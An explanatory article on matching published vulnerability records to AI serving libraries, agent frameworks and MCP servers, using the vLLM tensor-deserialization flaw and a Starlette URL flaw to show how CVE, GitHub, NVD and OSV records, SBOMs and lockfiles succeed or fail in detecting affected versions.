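# Matching Known Vulnerabilities to AI Agent Frameworks and Model-Serving Libraries

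## How a flaw in AI software becomes a searchable record

Vulnerability matching means comparing the software an organisation has installed with public records of security flaws, to learn whether any installed version has a published flaw. Administrators have long done this for operating systems, web servers and programming libraries. The practice now extends to the programs that run AI models and connect them to other systems.

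### The software

A serving library, such as vLLM, SGLang or Ollama, loads a model and answers requests to it. An agent framework, such as LangChain, CrewAI or Langflow, connects a language model to tools, memory and other programs so that the model can act. An MCP server provides tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared format, so developers don't have to write a new connector for every pair of agent and tool.

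Suppose an employee asks a help-desk assistant built by their company why a laptop order failed. A program built on LangChain receives the question and forwards it to vLLM, which runs the model on a machine with graphics processors. The model outputs a request to look up the order. LangChain passes that request to an MCP server connected to the purchasing database, gets the order back, and sends it to vLLM with the original question. The model then outputs the answer the employee reads. Each of the three programs also depends on other packages (vLLM, for instance, uses the numerical library PyTorch), and an attacker may need a flaw in only one program or package.

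Most flaws in AI software are of familiar types. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026 and that mention language-model software. They found no type of coding weakness unique to that software. Code injection was the most common, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization with 22 each. The advisories have no field to mark a package as AI software, so the researchers had to search for words like "llm" and "langchain" and then sort the 133 affected packages by hand. Of those, 33 had little to do with language models. Without such a field, an organisation has to look up each package it runs by name.

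### A bug in how vLLM loads tensors

One of the 22 deserialization cases is the vLLM advisory GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf. Deserialization turns stored or transmitted bytes back into an object a program can use. It is risky when the bytes come from an untrusted source.

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into numbered tokens and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* explains that a client can skip those steps and send the embeddings itself, as an encoded tensor (PyTorch's name for an array of numbers) inside the request. The server decodes the bytes and loads the tensor with PyTorch's `torch.load()`. It checks that the result is a tensor in one of three permitted number formats, then calls `to_dense()`.

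The problem occurs in that last call. A sparse tensor saves space by storing only some values, each with an index for its position, and `to_dense()` writes each value into its place in a full-sized array. If an index points past the end of the array, `to_dense()` writes the value into memory outside it. PyTorch can check the indices first, but that check is off by default, and vLLM had not turned it on. OSV, an open database that describes flaws by package and version, has a copy of the advisory. According to that copy, *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025), a crafted tensor can crash the server and might let the sender run code on it.

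### From private report to public record

Omri Fainaro and Bary Levy of the AXION Security Research Team found the bug and went through coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately and agreeing when to publish it, usually once a fix exists. vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* describes what should happen next. A small team receives the report through a private GitHub channel, confirms the problem, works out a fix with the maintainers and drafts an advisory with the reporter. The maintainers release a fixed version, and the team then publishes the advisory. The team tries to keep the time between any public hint of the flaw and the release as short as possible.

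Meanwhile the flaw needs a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) ID, a number that people outside GitHub can use. Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can assign one, and each CNA covers a stated scope. *The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) gives the example of the Apache Software Foundation, which assigns IDs to flaws in its own projects. GitHub was the CNA for vLLM. It reserved CVE-2025-62164 on 7 October 2025 and published the CVE record, the structured entry under that number, on 21 November, so the number had no public description for about six weeks (*VLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE*, MITRE, 2025). MITRE is the American non-profit that runs the CVE programme.

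The vLLM advisory came out a few hours before the CVE record. GitHub gives every advisory in its database a GHSA identifier, which contains three random groups of four characters, whether or not a CVE ID exists. According to GitHub's *Global security advisories*, its staff review each advisory that a project publishes on the site and link the ones they accept to a package in a registry such as PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. GitHub also automatically imports entries from the US National Vulnerability Database and labels them "unreviewed". Dependabot, GitHub's alerting tool, sends no alerts for unreviewed entries. The vLLM advisory passed review on 20 November.

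The National Vulnerability Database, NVD for short, came next. The US standards agency NIST runs it. NVD copies in every CVE record, and its analysts then add severity scores, weakness types and product lists to some of them, a step known as enrichment; since April 2026 NIST (2026) has reserved it for the records it ranks as most pressing. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025), a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces the NVD entry after the analysts had finished with it. Set side by side, the three versions of the vLLM flaw look like this:

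| Field | GitHub advisory | CVE record | NVD entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published (UTC) | 20 November 2025, 20:59 | 21 November, 01:18 | 21 November, 02:15 |
| Name | `vllm` on PyPI | vendor `vllm-project`, product `vllm` | vendor `vllm`, product `vllm` |
| Affected range | 0.10.2 up to, but excluding, 0.11.1 | the same | the same, plus two test releases of 0.11.1 |
| Fixed version | 0.11.1 | 0.11.1 | 0.11.1, as the excluded upper limit |
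| Weakness types | CWE-20, 123, 502, 787 | the same | the same, supplied by GitHub |
| Severity | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8, supplied by GitHub |

### Reading the fields

Even the package name appears in three versions in the table. NVD names software using Common Platform Enumeration (CPE). Its name for this package begins `cpe:2.3:a:vllm:vllm`, where `a` means application and the next two parts are the vendor and product. GitHub had put `vllm-project` in the vendor field, after the project's GitHub account name. A program that compares the two vendor names exactly will not match them, though a person can easily see that they refer to the same thing.

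Package-based databases avoid the vendor question by identifying software by its name in a package registry. The package URL, or purl, for vLLM is `pkg:pypi/vllm`, and the purl for version 0.11.0 is `pkg:pypi/vllm@0.11.0`. OSV's *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE*, an entry from the Python community's advisory database, includes the purl. It also lists the CVE ID and the GHSA identifier as aliases, which confirms that all these records concern one flaw. The entry dates from 7 July 2026, more than seven months after the others.

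The affected range is the set of versions that contain the flaw according to the record. The advisory gives two inconsistent ranges. The one in its opening sentence is "0.10.2 and later", with no upper limit, while the structured range below it stops before 0.11.1 and covers two releases on PyPI, 0.10.2 and 0.11.0. Scanners use the structured range, so the opening sentence doesn't affect them, but a person who reads only the summary could conclude that no safe version exists.

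The weakness types come from the Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, a catalogue of kinds of software flaw. The four assigned to this bug describe different stages of the same failure. CWE-20 is improper input validation, the missing check. CWE-502 is deserialization of untrusted data, the operation that lacked the check. CWE-787 is an out-of-bounds write, and CWE-123 is a write where the attacker chooses both the content and the location. A search for any of these numbers would find the advisory, but a tally that counts every CWE would count it four times.

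Then there is the severity score. It follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10. Whoever scores a flaw answers a fixed set of questions about it, and a formula turns the answers into a number. GitHub's answers were that an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, that the attack is simple, that the attacker needs a low level of privilege and no help from a user, and that success does high damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under CVSS 3.1 each answer has a weight:

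- Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84

The sum is 8.71, which the standard rounds up to 8.8, in the "high" band. The 0.62 is the weight for "low privileges", but Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the same route into the server as unauthenticated. With "no privileges", the weight becomes 0.85, exploitability rises to about 3.89, and the score is 9.8, or "critical". The right choice probably depends on whether the operator requires a login to reach the server. A company that patches critical flaws within days and high ones within a month would therefore be setting its deadline by a judgement about somebody else's installation.

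The score also doesn't measure how likely an attack is. A separate system, EPSS, estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its estimate for this flaw was just under 1 per cent in November 2026, according to the figures CIRCL reproduces.

### When an alert appears

A scanner compares installed components with vulnerability records or tests for flaws directly. Scanners that compare components with records usually start from a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a system's components. Mandl and Mandl break this kind of scanner's work into steps: it identifies the components, standardizes their names and versions, finds the matching records, and compares versions.

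In the help-desk system, the SBOM might contain `pkg:pypi/vllm@0.11.0`. The scanner looks up `vllm` under PyPI and finds GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf. That advisory affects versions from 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.11.1, so the scanner raises an alert for 0.11.0.

The scanner could raise that alert only because a record of the flaw existed, the record and the scanner used the same name for the software, and the installed version was in the affected range. If any of these conditions fails, the scanner reports nothing, just as it would for safe software. Each condition has failed for the vLLM flaw at some point.

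The flaw had no public advisory until 20 November 2025. The finders knew about it and GitHub had already reserved a number for it, but a scanner that relied on published records could not have found it.

CIRCL's *fkie_cve-2025-62164* (2025) preserves the NVD entry as it stood on the afternoon of 21 November, marked "Undergoing Analysis". The entry had a description and a score, but its list of affected products was empty, so a scanner that relied only on NVD's CPE names could not have matched it to any installed program. NVD's analysts probably added the product names on 4 December, the date of the last change on NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*. If so, that scanner would have missed the flaw for about two weeks, while one that used GitHub's package names could have caught it from the first evening.

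A database can hold several forms of the same vulnerability record, and some may not match the affected software. Besides the GitHub and Python entries, OSV holds its own conversion of the CVE record, OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025), which it ties to vLLM's source-code repository instead of the PyPI package. The conversion lists five affected version labels, all of them test releases. It omits 0.10.2 and 0.11.0, the two ordinary releases that contain the flaw.

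The version condition failed last, because the fix was incomplete. In January 2026 a second advisory appeared, OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026). Its summary, "vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164", doesn't mention the incomplete fix, but the text below it explains that version 0.11.1 had only switched prompt embeddings off by default. The index check was still missing, so a malformed tensor could still crash the server if an operator switched the feature back on. The second advisory extends the affected range to everything before 0.13.0, which adds 0.11.1, 0.11.2 and 0.12.0. It also dates PyTorch's decision to leave the check off to roughly version 2.0, rather than the 2.8.0 given in the first advisory, so having an older copy of PyTorch is not a good reason to assume a server is safe.

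OSV's January entry for the second advisory has no CVE alias and no NVD publication date. A scanner that works only from CVE records would find vLLM 0.12.0 outside the original affected range and raise no alert. A scanner that uses GitHub's advisories would raise an alert for every copy of 0.12.0, even where prompt embeddings haven't been turned on, because the affected range specifies only version numbers, not settings.

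## Listing the AI components in use and their exact versions

The alert for vLLM 0.11.0 depended on an inventory that listed vLLM with the right version. For the help-desk assistant, the inventory has to cover three programs, possibly on three machines, and every package installed with them. No single file or command lists all of these, so an administrator usually starts with the files that describe the software and then checks them against what is installed and running.

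### From the lockfile to the running server

A Python project normally lists the packages its developers use directly in a file such as `requirements.txt` or `pyproject.toml`, often with a range of acceptable versions. A lockfile, such as `poetry.lock`, lists the exact version of every package the installer chose, including indirect dependencies (packages that other packages need), so it is the better place to start if one exists.

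*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) tested how well two popular SBOM generators, Syft and Trivy, read lockfiles from Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects. The tools produced identical lists that matched the lockfiles completely, including all 1,997 entries in the 65 Python lockfiles. Because the lockfiles were also the reference for scoring, this result shows that the tools copy a lockfile faithfully, but not whether a server runs what the lockfile lists.

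Projects often have no lockfile to copy. The researchers counted only lockfiles from Poetry, not from other package managers such as uv, and found them in 23 of the 243 Python projects in the sample. They tried to generate lockfiles for the other 220 and succeeded for 42. A lockfile generated today lists the versions available today, so it is poor evidence of what someone installed months ago.

Syft and Trivy returned empty SBOMs for `package-lock.json`, the lockfile of the JavaScript package manager npm, at least in the releases that Zhou and colleagues tried. Many MCP servers are npm packages. Somebody should check that an SBOM contains a plausible number of components before scanning it, because a scanner would report no vulnerabilities for an empty list.

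The next step is to check what is installed on the machine. `pip list` prints the name and version of every package in one Python environment, including indirect dependencies. It leaves out other environments on the same machine, JavaScript packages and the operating system's own libraries. It also reads versions from disk, so if someone upgrades vLLM without restarting the server, `pip list` shows the new version while the server still runs the old code it loaded at startup. vLLM and Ollama return the version of the running server over the network, at `/version` and `/api/version` respectively, but not the versions of its dependencies.

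Many organisations run vLLM from a container image, a packaged file system that holds the program and most of what it needs. Syft and Trivy can unpack an image and read the operating system's package database and the metadata that each Python package leaves on disk. They find system libraries that `pip list` omits. They can miss programs compiled or copied into the image without package metadata, and they miss anything the container downloads after it starts. The inventory should include the image's digest, a hash of its contents, because a publisher can move a tag such as `latest` to a different image at any time.

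The results go into a software bill of materials (SBOM). *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries, sets out what an SBOM should contain. It asks for all indirect dependencies, a hash of each component and whether the author made the list before, during or after the build. The stage matters because a list made from source code can differ from one made from the finished image. If a component has no version number, the author should write "unknown" instead of leaving a blank, and can add the source commit hash, which identifies an exact state of the code.

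CISA wants SBOMs to be complete enough that if a component isn't listed, readers can conclude that a new flaw in it doesn't affect them. Few SBOMs are good enough for that. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) cites a study in which only 7 per cent of SBOMs had every field that the 2021 version of the list made mandatory. Even an SBOM with all those fields will usually omit code that developers copied by hand from another project.

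### How AI components lose their version numbers

Suppose the help-desk team's `requirements.txt` contains `vllm>=0.10.2`. This allows any release from 0.10.2 onwards, and a fresh install normally fetches the newest one compatible with the rest of the system.

| | Fresh install on 1 November 2025 | Fresh install on 10 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Version installed | 0.11.0 | 0.12.0 |
| In the range of the first vLLM advisory | yes | no |
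| In the range of the January 2026 advisory | yes | yes |

Two servers built from the same project file would have different vulnerability results, and the file doesn't show which version each server has installed. The inventory entry for the first server should be `pkg:pypi/vllm@0.11.0`, with the hash of the installed package file and the date. The team can also put `vllm==0.11.0`, or preferably a patched version, in the project file and use a lockfile to pin the dependencies.

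Other ways of installing AI software leave even less to go on:

| How the component arrives | What the configuration usually gives | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| MCP server started by `npx` or `uvx` | a package name | the version that ran, and its dependencies |
| Nightly build | the word "nightly" or a date | the full version string and the commit |
| Install from a Git branch | the branch name | the full commit hash |
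| Numbered build | a build number | the build number and the commit |
| Vendor's container image | the vendor's tag | the image digest and the upstream version inside |

MCP servers are probably the easiest components to overlook. An agent's configuration often starts one with a command such as `npx -y example-server` or `uvx example-server`. These commands download and run a package without adding it to any project file. If the command doesn't specify a version, the first launch generally fetches the newest release, and later launches may reuse a stored copy. Two employees with the same configuration can therefore run different versions, and a scan of the agent's own lockfile won't detect either one.

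Writing `example-server@1.4.2` fixes the server's version, but its dependencies can still change at the next fresh download because package authors usually specify them as version ranges. To find the exact dependency versions, an administrator has to inspect the stored copy on each machine or install the server permanently with its own lockfile.

A package installed from a Git branch may keep the same version number through hundreds of changes. pip saves the commit hash at installation, and `pip freeze` prints it, though `pip list` doesn't. Nightly builds of vLLM have version strings that end in a shortened commit hash, which makes them precise enough to record, but scanners sometimes can't determine where they fall between two ordinary releases. llama.cpp, another serving library, labels its releases with build numbers such as `b5000`, which show the order of the builds but can't be compared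 with a range written in ordinary version numbers.

Vendor images add a second numbering scheme. NVIDIA, for example, publishes a vLLM image with tags made from the year and month, such as `25.09`. A scanner that mistook 25.09 for the vLLM version would place it far above 0.11.1 and report no vulnerabilities. The vendor may also have backported a fix, meaning it added the fix to an older release without moving to the newer upstream version. In its guidelines on SBOMs for AI, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommends showing when one component derives from another, so that readers can recognise backported and forked software.

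### Exact versions with known flaws

Pinning a version makes a component easier to identify, but the pinned version may be vulnerable. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the code repositories of 52 open language models, including StarCoder and Qwen. They extracted 482 packages from the import statements, including 388 from outside Python's standard library. They used data from the security company Snyk to collect 890 known vulnerabilities in those packages.

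The researchers checked `requirements.txt` and `setup.py` to see which versions the projects accepted. They found such files in 33 repositories (a table in the same paper has 30), and 25 of the 33 accepted at least one version with a known flaw. Of the exact pins, such as StarCoder's `transformers==4.28.1`, 19.8 per cent specified a vulnerable version, and 28.5 per cent of the version ranges included one.

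Liu and colleagues counted a range as vulnerable if any version in it had a flaw, even though a fresh install might fetch a newer release with the fix. An exact pin to a vulnerable version installs that version every time, so their results don't show that ranges are riskier than pins. Their sample consists of the models' own repositories, and a company that serves Qwen through vLLM may never install the packages listed there.

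A stronger reason to keep inventories up to date is that half of the flaws in the study became public more than 56.2 months after the first affected release. A list that matches no known flaws today may match some years later. Few projects seem to have gone back to check, since only 9 of the 52 repositories had merged a change related to a vulnerability.

Language models now choose some of these versions. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow. The models had to specify package versions in a comment beside each import in one condition, and in a `requirements.txt` file in the other. The researchers then looked up those versions in OSV data from February 2026.

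| Range across the ten models | Comments beside imports | `requirements.txt` |
|---|---|---|
| Library uses for which the model gave a version | 26.83–95.18% | 6.45–59.19% |
| Tasks with at least one vulnerable version | 36.70–55.70% | 21.80–44.30% |

The models were least likely to give a version in the requirements file, which is the file an installer reads. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of any model in comments and the lowest in requirements files.

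The second row needs more caution. Where a model gave no version, the researchers filled in the newest release as of February 2026 and counted it towards the 36.70–55.70 per cent, although the paper presents that range as the result of versions the models specified. The most common vulnerable entry was Django 6.0.1, with 400 occurrences across all ten models. Django's developers released it in January 2026, after the training data of nine of the models ended, so the researchers probably filled in most of those 400. The test also used only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, which makes the rates higher than they would be for a random selection of packages.

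The evidence that the models tend to choose old releases is better. Three quarters of the version comments for the `requests` library named 2.31.0, which has known flaws, and each model's median choice was 9 to 31 months older than its own knowledge cutoff. An instruction to avoid versions with known CVEs hardly helped, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the share of exposed tasks rose from 50.5 to 54.8 per cent. When Wang and colleagues instead supplied a recommended version for each library, chosen with vulnerability data, exposure fell to between 10.9 and 27.6 per cent. A team that accepts generated code should therefore use current vulnerability data to choose the versions, and record them in a lockfile.

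### Starlette, a dependency of a dependency

Both studies concentrated on packages that a developer or a model had named, but installers also bring in those packages' dependencies. vLLM's web server uses the FastAPI framework, which uses Starlette to handle incoming web requests. Installing from a project file with the single line `vllm` puts all three on the machine. The security vendor Penligent notes that developers also use Starlette directly.

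In May 2026 Red Hat opened a tracking entry, *CVE-2026-48710 starlette* (2026), for a flaw in how Starlette handled web addresses. A web request contains a path, such as `/admin`, and a Host header with the name of the site. Starlette used the raw path to decide which code to run. It also assembled a full address, `request.url`, from the header and the path, without checking that the header was valid. A malformed header could make the path in `request.url` differ from the one Starlette served, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48710* (2026). If an application used `request.url` to decide whether a visitor had to log in, an attacker could get past the check.

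Not every application makes such a check, but an operator has to know that Starlette is installed before asking whether theirs does. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-161* lists every version of the PyPI package `starlette` before 1.0.1 as affected. A search for "vllm" or "fastapi" wouldn't find that record, and neither would a scan of the one-line project file. A lockfile, `pip list` or an unpacked image would show the package. For copies installed from Git, OSV's *CVE-2026-48710* also gives the commit that contains the fix, so the operator can check whether the installed code includes it.

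The help-desk system may well have two copies of Starlette. The official Python toolkit for MCP also depends on it, and if the purchasing server uses that toolkit in its own environment, upgrading vLLM's copy doesn't change the other. CISA asks SBOM authors to list such copies separately when their details differ, and to show which component depends on which. Knowing the dependencies also helps with the repair, because if the installed FastAPI release doesn't accept Starlette 1.0.1, the administrator has to upgrade FastAPI as well.

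### SBOM formats for AI

An ordinary SBOM can list vLLM, FastAPI and Starlette, but it wasn't designed to describe a model's weights or training data. The two main formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security non-profit OWASP, now have fields for models and datasets, including their origins and licences. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group has proposed seven groups of fields for organisations to fill in, in addition to the ordinary SBOM. These include a model's name, version and producer, and a hash of its weights.

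The G7 list is voluntary, although its title calls the fields "minimum elements". In *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that 48 optional fields can hardly serve as a minimum, and that entries such as "security controls" are too open-ended for different organisations to fill in consistently. They describe practical use of the new AI fields in SPDX and CycloneDX as "nascent".

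Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 models from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The AI bills of materials it produced scored an average of 54.31 out of 100 for completeness. Every file had a name, a version and a package URL (purl) for the model. About 73 per cent had a licence and 39 per cent listed datasets, but only 211 files had a description that wasn't placeholder text. Two fields, for the system's type of autonomy and its compliance with standards, were empty in every file, probably because the generator never fills them, whatever the model's publisher has written.

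Newer tools may do better. *AIGen* (2026) combines data from model-development systems with text written by a language model to produce SPDX files. In a trial on eight projects, the structured fields were highly accurate, but the free text had problems.

The OWASP generator describes a model but not the software that runs it. For vulnerability matching, this gap matters more than a missing licence or dataset, which makes little difference. Even a complete file for a Qwen model would be the same whether a company loaded the model with vLLM 0.11.0 or 0.13.0. Friedman and Leiserson want every AI bill of materials to include, or come with, a full SBOM that covers agent infrastructure and the layers that connect tools. An administrator looking for known flaws should complete that SBOM first. Of the AI fields, the hash of the weights is probably the most useful to add, because a publisher can replace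 a model file without changing its name.

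## Choosing databases: what each one records about AI software

A complete inventory of the help-desk system would list `vllm` and `starlette` from PyPI, an MCP server from npm, the system libraries in a container image and the GPU driver. No single vulnerability database covers all of these well. The databases also copy from one another, so an administrator who looks up a flaw in four of them may find four copies of one person's entry.

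### Who writes the entries

| Database | Who writes the entries | How it names software | What it tends to leave out | When an entry appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE list | the CNA that assigned the number | vendor and product, sometimes a purl | flaws that nobody has asked a CNA to number | when the CNA publishes it |
| NVD | the CNA, with additions by NIST's analysts to some records | CPE | flaws without a CVE ID, and CPE names for many that have one | about an hour after the CVE record; the additions come later or never |
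| GitHub Advisory Database | project maintainers and GitHub's staff, plus imports | registry and package name | packages outside 12 supported ecosystems | sometimes before the CVE record |
| OSV | the databases it collects from | package name or purl, sometimes a Git commit | flaws that none of those databases hold | after the original entry |
| Python advisory database | the Python packaging community | PyPI package name | everything outside PyPI | irregularly |
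| EUVD | mostly CNAs, through copied CVE records | vendor and product | much the same flaws as the CVE list | after the original entry |
| GCVE | independent numbering authorities, plus copied CVE records | depends on the authority | flaws that no authority has numbered | when the authority publishes it |

NVD's copy of the vLLM record appeared 57 minutes after the original, within the usual delay of up to an hour given in NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*. The Python community's database added the same flaw late, which is a reason not to rely on it alone, though one late entry doesn't show how slow it usually is. GitHub and OSV both import the Python database's entries.

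Dependency-Track is an open-source program that compares SBOMs with vulnerability data. Dependency-Track's *About vulnerability data sources* rates NVD as the broadest source for operating systems, firmware and network equipment, but considers its CPE names a poor fit for open-source packages. It adds that GitHub's advisories often appear before the NVD entry and have more detail about the package. OSV, which Google maintains, combines GitHub's advisories with those of the Python community and many others. Dependency-Track's *OSV* says the database also links the different IDs for one flaw, so a scanner can merge the duplicates.

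OSV also has an advantage for container images. OSV's *Data sources* lists Debian, Alpine, AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux, so the same database can cover vLLM and the system libraries installed beside it. GitHub's database has no entries for those distributions' packages. It does have advisories for malicious npm packages, including 7,197 published in 2025. These aren't ordinary vulnerabilities, but they matter to anyone whose agents download MCP servers from npm.

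The two European systems are newer. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, opened the European Vulnerability Database (EUVD) in 2025. The EUVD assigns its own numbers, but most of its entries repeat CVE records, so it probably adds little about a Python package. CIRCL started GCVE so that independent authorities could number flaws without waiting for a central body. GCVE also converts existing CVE IDs, so the flaw in GCVE's *CVE-2026-28475* (2026) also has the number GCVE-0-2026-28475. A scanner that treated the two numbers as different flaws would report the same flaw twice.

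Sites such as RadioCSIRT's *Vulnerability-Lookup* let people search many of these sources together, including national databases, suppliers' notices and lists of exploited flaws. This helps when investigating a particular flaw, but is less useful for checking hundreds of packages automatically, which depends on consistent names.

Some flaws appear in none of the seven databases. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic published figures, reproduced in a mailing-list post on Openwall (2026), on flaws it had reported to 281 open-source projects of all kinds. To Anthropic's knowledge, maintainers had fixed 97 of the flaws, and 88 of those had a CVE record or a GitHub advisory. Maintainers fixed the other nine without publishing an advisory. Users would have to read the release notes or the code changes to learn of those, and some release notes don't mention security.

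### NIST's policy of 15 April 2026

NVD used to try to enrich every CVE record. Its analysts are contractors, and their contract lapsed in February 2024, leaving NVD short of staff until late November. The inspector general of the US Commerce Department found that NIST had known for two years that it would need a new contract but had no replacement ready, according to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). The backlog grew from around 13,000 records in 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025, even though the analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year.

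On 15 April 2026 NIST gave up the aim of enriching everything. It now gives priority to three groups of flaws:

- those in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, which NIST aims to enrich within one business day of their listing
- those in software that the US federal government uses
- those in "critical software", as Executive Order 14028 defines it

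NIST still copies all other CVE records into NVD but labels them "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". It also moved the backlog of records published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Analysts may return to these records if they have time, and anyone can email to request enrichment of a particular one.

Suppose a CNA publishes a new LangChain flaw that falls outside the three groups. NVD will soon show the description, the links and any score the CNA supplied, but not CPE names chosen by NIST's analysts. A scanner that matches only on those names can't connect the record to the LangChain in the inventory, so it reports nothing. The vLLM flaw had the same gap for about two weeks, but the LangChain gap may never close. A scanner that reads the product and version fields in the original CVE record could still find a match.

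Two smaller changes affect the entries that remain. NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. For the vLLM flaw, NVD would then have only GitHub's score, which assumes the attacker needs low privileges, unless an analyst noticed a problem or a user asked for a second score. NIST also now reanalyses an enriched record after a CNA changes it only if it knows that the change materially affects NIST's own data. If a CNA widens the range of affected versions, NVD's range might therefore stay narrow until somebody tells NIST.

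An AI package might still count as critical software if any of its components runs with elevated privileges, has direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources, controls access to data or industrial equipment, or performs a function critical to trust, including work outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access. vLLM answers network requests and runs on graphics processors, so there is a good case for including it. The case is also good for an agent framework that can run system commands, or an MCP server that controls who may read a purchasing database. It is weaker for a package that only formats prompts.

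A broad reading of the definition would cover almost any server program and save NIST little work, so NIST presumably reads it more narrowly. Federal use is even harder to judge from outside, because an administrator at a private company can't know what every agency has installed. It is safer to check the status label on each NVD record than to infer the status from the package's importance.

### How many CVEs appeared in 2026

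NIST said it adopted the new policy because submissions had grown. They rose 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than in the same months of 2025. Most of the increase came after that.

| Count or forecast | Period | CVE records |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general's projection, May 2026 | all of 2026 | more than 60,000 |
| Count reported in September 2026 | 1 January to 18 September | more than 67,000 |
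| CVEForecast.org, September 2026 | all of 2026 | 96,000 |
| Lbath and colleagues | January to October | 89,749 |

The two middle rows come from Infosecurity Magazine (2026). The last comes from *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at NIST and two universities, which also counted 39,638 records for the same ten months of 2025. The figures differ mainly because they stop on different dates. *SoK* reports 16,949 records in October alone, which leaves 72,800 at the end of September and is consistent with 67,000 on 18 September. The forecasts were too low, since at October's pace the total would have passed 96,000 before the middle of November.

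NVD's analysts enriched about 3,500 records a month in 2025, their best year. Nearly five times that many new records arrived in October, so even without the April policy, most new records would now go without CPE names for a long time.

Six CNAs accounted for two thirds of the increase: GitHub, the security company VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel project, Google's Chrome team and Microsoft. GitHub and VulnCheck assign CVE IDs to flaws in open-source AI projects. AI tools probably contributed to the growth by finding bugs faster, but only 2,290 of the records list an AI system as the finder. Lbath and colleagues treat that as a minimum, since most records don't list any tool.

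Two US agencies have since proposed reforms, but neither plan yet changes the data a scanner receives. In August NIST requested comments on modernising NVD, with 30 questions and a deadline of 13 October. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that NIST wants more automation and faster data. The most relevant question for matching is whether the present identifiers and product-naming schemes are sufficient. ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) highlights that question for people who work on standards. If NIST adopted package names alongside CPE, NVD would become much more useful for Python and npm software.

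CISA, which sponsors the CVE programme, published a framework on 22 September that divides the quality of CVE data into four parts: governance, participation, infrastructure and the content of records. Its suggested measures include how many records meet set criteria and how often CNAs have to correct them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the framework sets no targets or deadlines.

CISA has run its own enrichment project, Vulnrichment, since May 2024. The inspector general found that CISA and NIST used the same contractor and in many cases did the same work on the same flaws, and that nearly 80 per cent of submissions already had a severity score. The inspector general's more immediate proposal was to reduce this duplication, which would free analysts to add product names that CNAs often don't supply in CPE form. NIST had until 25 July to produce an action plan. In late August NIST (2026)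 announced a webinar on the early results of a tool already in use at NVD, but the April criteria still appear to be in place.

### OpenClaw's advisories without CVE IDs

NVD and the CVE list don't cover flaws that have no CVE ID, and in early 2026 the AI project OpenClaw published well over a hundred such flaws. OpenClaw, first released as Clawdbot and then renamed Moltbot, is an agent that people run on their own computers and connect to chat services, files and system commands. It became the most-starred repository on GitHub within weeks, and security researchers began to examine it. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the project published more than 200 GitHub advisories within three weeks of its sudden popularity.

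VulnCheck counted 170 OpenClaw flaws without a CVE ID. In late February it called "dibs" on all of them, an informal way for CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to tell each other that they mean to assess a flaw and may assign it an ID. Customers had been asking about them, and Caitlin Condon, VulnCheck's vice president of research, wanted CVE records to exist before attackers started exploiting the flaws. The company had already written to two OpenClaw maintainers. One didn't answer, and the other replied, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks," referring to GitHub Security Advisories.

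MITRE refused the request. It replied that a CNA can call dibs on a particular vulnerability that meets the programme's criteria, but can't mark a whole supplier as "hot" just because the supplier has published many advisories. VulnCheck accepted that a bulk request was probably the wrong format. Any CNA could still assess the advisories individually.

People in the field disagreed about whether this mattered. Josh Bressers, of the software security company Anchore, thought MITRE was being pedantic with someone who had offered to do the work. He said many organisations ignore any flaw without a CVE ID. Alexandre Dulaunoy, who leads CIRCL's security research team, questioned the need for CVE IDs when GitHub's advisories are already documented and public. He wants people to treat several databases as equals instead of depending on one central source.

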